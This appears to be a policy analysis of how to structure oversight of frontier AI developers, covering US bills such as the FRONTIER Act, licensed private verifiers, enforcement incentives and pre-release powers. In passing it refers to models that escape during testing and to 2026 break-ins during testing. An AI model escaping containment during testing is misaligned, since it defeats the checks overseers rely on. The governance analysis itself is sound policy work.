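Several American bills would create a central regulator. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill sets a penalty of $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

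Democratic senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim want an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. Their bill would also require developers to share new models with the government before release, as Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. The senators tried to force a vote, but a Republican objection blocked it, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. These bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

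The first argument for centralization is that few people can test a frontier model, and dividing them among many offices could leave each office with too few. A central regulator can also treat every developer alike, and a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters. Large German banks stopped understating their risks when the European Central Bank took over from national supervisors, which supports the argument about consistency.

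In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and other treaties to examine whether the world should have a single AI institution. They found that centralization saves money, makes it easier for poorer countries and civil society groups to take part, and gives an institution more power. For example, the World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

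Their main worry about a central body is that it would be brittle. It gives companies one place to lobby, may adapt slowly, and puts many issues at risk if it fails. If it survives without achieving anything, it can also block better attempts, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". But they note that having many bodies doesn't prevent capture, because powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting. This applies to frontier developers, any of which could hire lobbyists in fifty state capitals.

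Some of this history applies poorly to a national regulator. Cihon and colleagues point out that trade talks among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while a later round among 125 took 91 months. Congress, by contrast, can create an office with one vote. Political pressure is the more serious danger for a national regulator. The Trump administration's measures against Anthropic suggest that a central regulator could be too harsh on a developer the president dislikes and too lenient on one the president favours.

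Early cases are also riskier for a central regulator. If the EU's courts decide that the AI Act doesn't cover models that escape during testing, the AI Office will lose its power over those escapes in 27 countries at once.

### A lead regulator that others can overrule

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, other authorities could toughen Ireland's draft decisions but do little about cases that Ireland never finished. An American version might make California's attorney general the lead regulator for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, and let other states object to weak settlements. California would then have much the same reason to be lenient as state bank examiners, because its economy benefits from these companies.

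This arrangement also works poorly for duties that are hard to verify. Authorities that object to a draft decision rely mainly on the lead's file. They can argue that a fine is too low or that the lead has misread the law, but if the lead never tested the developer's security, the file won't show what a test would have found.

Under the AI Act, national authorities can ask the AI Office to act on products that the Office supervises, but they can't overrule a refusal.

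### Several regulators with parallel powers

American states are the clearest example of the benefits of parallel powers. When the federal government brought no case over ChatGPT's safety claims, Florida and eight other states could sue without anyone's permission. OpenAI can't avoid these states' powers by moving, because they depend on where the company does business.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralized system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. That is true, but it is less reassuring if the institutions all rely on the same sources, as seems likely for AI.

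States can also experiment with different rules, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls them laboratories of democracy. It finds that the same four measures for frontier developers keep appearing in American and foreign legislation. It also reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while the ones that became law mostly copied what companies already did. State laws have therefore tested very little that the industry hadn't already accepted.

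Local knowledge probably matters less for frontier models than for banks, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is the same in every state. However, local authorities are better placed to notice how people use the model, for instance in schools.

Opponents of parallel powers say they cause duplication and confusion. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes existing efforts by states, companies and the White House as uncoordinated. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing.

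Regulators can also give conflicting orders. Cihon and colleagues cite the ozone treaty, which for years encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate. AI developers could face a similar conflict. Rep. Lieu's office writes in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve model weights and usage records for investigators after certain incidents. Those records might contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR limits how long a company may keep it.

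A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants both the federal government and the states to oversee frontier models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), it asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules. This would let states keep experimenting, but it would also keep the duplication that Londono objects to.

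Congress could instead write one set of rules and let many authorities enforce it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four co-sponsors, takes this approach. The act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the act's targets. But state attorneys general could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day. The act would remove differences between the states' rules but keep several enforcers, so enforcement could still be uneven. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still before House committees.

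### Private inspectors under public supervision

The FRONTIER Act would also create licensed "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The system would work as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses verifiers that can show sound methods and independence from the industry.
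2. The developer picks a verifier, pays it, and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

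Supporters expect competition to improve the inspectors. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation hopes that former engineers from AI companies and insurance veterans will found verifiers and build track records. The paper traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

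Verifiers would have far better access than most outside testers have today, and the developer couldn't veto a report before the government saw it. That should make it easier to check security controls and capability tests. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat did with their inspectors before the experiment there. The bill's safeguards include conflict-of-interest rules, an annual review by Congress's audit office of the verifiers' independence, and the loss of a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

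The small number of developers weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients. An honest but harsh report loses it one client with probability q. A soft report costs it the licence, and so all its clients, with probability p. Honesty pays if

q < n × p

If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, a verifier with five clients will be honest as long as the government catches more than 10% of soft reports, while a verifier with one client will be honest only if the government catches more than 50%. Few developers are large enough to need a verifier, so many verifiers might have only one or two clients.

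The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except lawsuits over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might take the job, since their insurers could hardly cover such losses. But the protection would also give verifiers less reason to be careful than certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland, which can be sued.

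The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or misleading the government, but it sets no specific fine for leaving a reported weakness uncorrected. The Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring corrections. If the Under Secretary did nothing, the system might not start, because the duty to hire a verifier begins only after the government licenses one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposals for a federal framework, warns that certified assessors and many of the necessary test methods do not yet exist and will take years to put in place. If Congress overrides state laws before then, developers could spend those years with neither state rules nor working federal ones.

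### Minimum budgets and staff

The evidence on regulators' resources is mixed. Money seemed to matter for regulators of investment advisers, but bank examiners' experience mattered more than their number. A legal minimum should therefore specify what the regulator must be able to do, such as test every new frontier model, and require salaries high enough to attract people who can do it.

The FRONTIER Act is weak on this point. It creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, and Trahan's summary mentions no money for it. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, the sponsors' June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing frontier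 models. That is $100 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every thirteen hours in the third quarter of 2026.

A legislature can always weaken a regulator by cutting its budget. Funding from a levy on developers would be harder to cut, although regulators funded by fees have a bad record. But if a developer owed the same levy no matter who supervised it, it couldn't threaten to take its money to another regulator, as Washington Mutual could.

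### Deadlines for stalled cases

The GDPR's new rules help a second authority step in when the lead authority misses a deadline, but nobody knows yet whether they will speed up cases. The argument for trying similar rules for AI rests on how slow some Irish cases have been.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue first, without waiting for the federal government to miss a deadline. But if the U.S. Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. The federal government could therefore protect a developer by filing a case and letting it drag on. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case resume if the federal one made no progress within a year.

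Tight deadlines might encourage regulators to close hard cases with a reprimand. The risk is smaller if the deadline covers only the next step, such as a statement of the suspected violations, and if the second authority can also take over a case the first closed without investigating.

### Rotation and random assignment

The strongest evidence for any of these remedies comes from an experiment in Gujarat. The government could make the same three changes for AI verifiers by assigning them at random, paying them from a common fund and rechecking their work. The risk of losing a client, q in the formula above, would then fall close to zero, and even a verifier with one client would gain little from a lenient report. Copying all three changes would be safest, since the experiment tested them together.

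The evidence for rotating inspectors is weaker. When federal and state examiners took turns inspecting American banks, the banks' ratings improved under the state examiners, so rotation helps only if all the inspectors are strict enough.

Developers would object that a new inspector needs months to understand their systems, and that more people would learn their secrets. The ECB's experience with German banks suggests the first objection is reasonable. Assignments of two or three years would reduce both problems. The government could also keep the regular verifier and send a second one to repeat part of its work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order this.

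### Shared technical evaluators

Several authorities could share one well-equipped testing centre and still decide punishments separately. Suppose, for illustration, that ten authorities would each independently detect 5% of violations. Together they would catch about 40%. A shared centre that caught 60% would detect more violations with one set of specialists instead of ten.

If the centre wrongly cleared a model, all ten authorities would probably clear it too. A developer would also need to influence only one laboratory. Two centres with different methods would offer some protection. If each independently caught 60% of violations, together they would catch 84%. Authorities should also remain free to commission their own tests when they distrust a result.

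No one has measured how well shared evaluators work for AI regulators. Anthropic's disagreement with the UK AI Security Institute suggests that even two expert organizations can interpret the same test results differently.

### Published enforcement statistics

A regulator's enforcement record affects other firms only if they know about it, as OSHA's press releases showed. But counts of cases or fines can mislead, as they do for the GDPR, and regulators that want good statistics may choose easy cases.

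Random inspections give better data on violations because they show how common violations are among firms nobody suspected. An AI regulator could also publish how often its own tests contradict a developer's report, how long its cases take, and how many it drops and why.

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports to Congress that combine safety incidents and leave out developers' names. That protects trade secrets, but customers and employees couldn't tell which developer had been careless. Publishing the incidents with developers' names after a delay would keep most of the protection and put some pressure on developers.

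### Checking the harder duties

The German privacy data only weakly support routine checks of the duties that firms tend to neglect. California's workplace inspections give a stronger reason to check physical conditions, or their AI equivalents, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet.

Random samples are likely to miss rare events. If four serious incidents each left one record among the 481 million that Anthropic searched, a random sample of a million records would have less than a 1% chance of including any of those four. An inspector could instead plant harmless imitation incidents and count how many the developer's monitoring catches.

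The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics have called even the June draft's audits "aggressive". These critics would have a good case against fines based on alignment tests that experts don't yet trust. The regulator can still run those tests to learn from them, and fine developers only for failures it can prove.

Another approach is to make developers prove that they are careful. In September, senators from both parties discussed giving developers a duty of care and letting the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Requiring evidence helps a regulator that knows less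 than the developer, but "reasonable" is vague, and a lenient regulator might accept a long document as proof.

### Powers before release

A regulator has the most influence over a developer that is waiting to go ahead, as Meta was when it paused its AI training in Europe. Regulators have another reason to act early on dangerous models, because nobody can recall a copy that criminals have downloaded.

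Oversight that starts at release comes too late for some risks, such as the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development and internal use as well as release. That would settle in American law whether oversight applies before release, which the EU is now debating. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. That is only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations might matter more.

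Under the bill, the Secretary could issue these orders only after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-ins would probably not have qualified. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow smaller steps, such as slowing a model down or limiting access to it. A regulator may be more willing to take such steps early than to use a drastic power at the last moment.

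Pre-release powers can delay useful products, and officials can abuse these powers. In August 2026 senators asked the administration what process and standards it uses to restrict advanced models (Sen. Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this concern by requiring written reasons and court review for orders, which expire after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. These limits protect developers from overzealous officials, but the Secretary could still ignore a verifier's warning because the bill doesn't require an order.

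### What one jurisdiction cannot reach

An American emergency order could stop Anthropic from serving a model to customers anywhere, because the company is in the United States, but it couldn't stop people abroad from running published weights. The European Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from the EU, but copies would remain on computers around the world. Large markets still have some influence over foreign developers that want to sell there, and a safeguard built into a model is also present when the model is used elsewhere.

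An international regulator would face a trade-off between breadth and depth, according to Cihon and colleagues, because strict rules attract few countries and loose rules achieve little. Their example is the Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The trade-off may be less severe for frontier AI. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most capable models, so a strict agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those models. But those two countries also have the most to lose from accepting limits.

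Cihon and colleagues note that moving negotiations to another forum can help. When talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty without the countries holding them back. The same tactic would achieve less in AI if the missing countries were the ones that build frontier models. National regulators could start more modestly by sharing test results and warning each other about incidents. This would make it harder for a lenient regulator to claim it hadn't known about a problem, though it wouldn't make that regulator strict.
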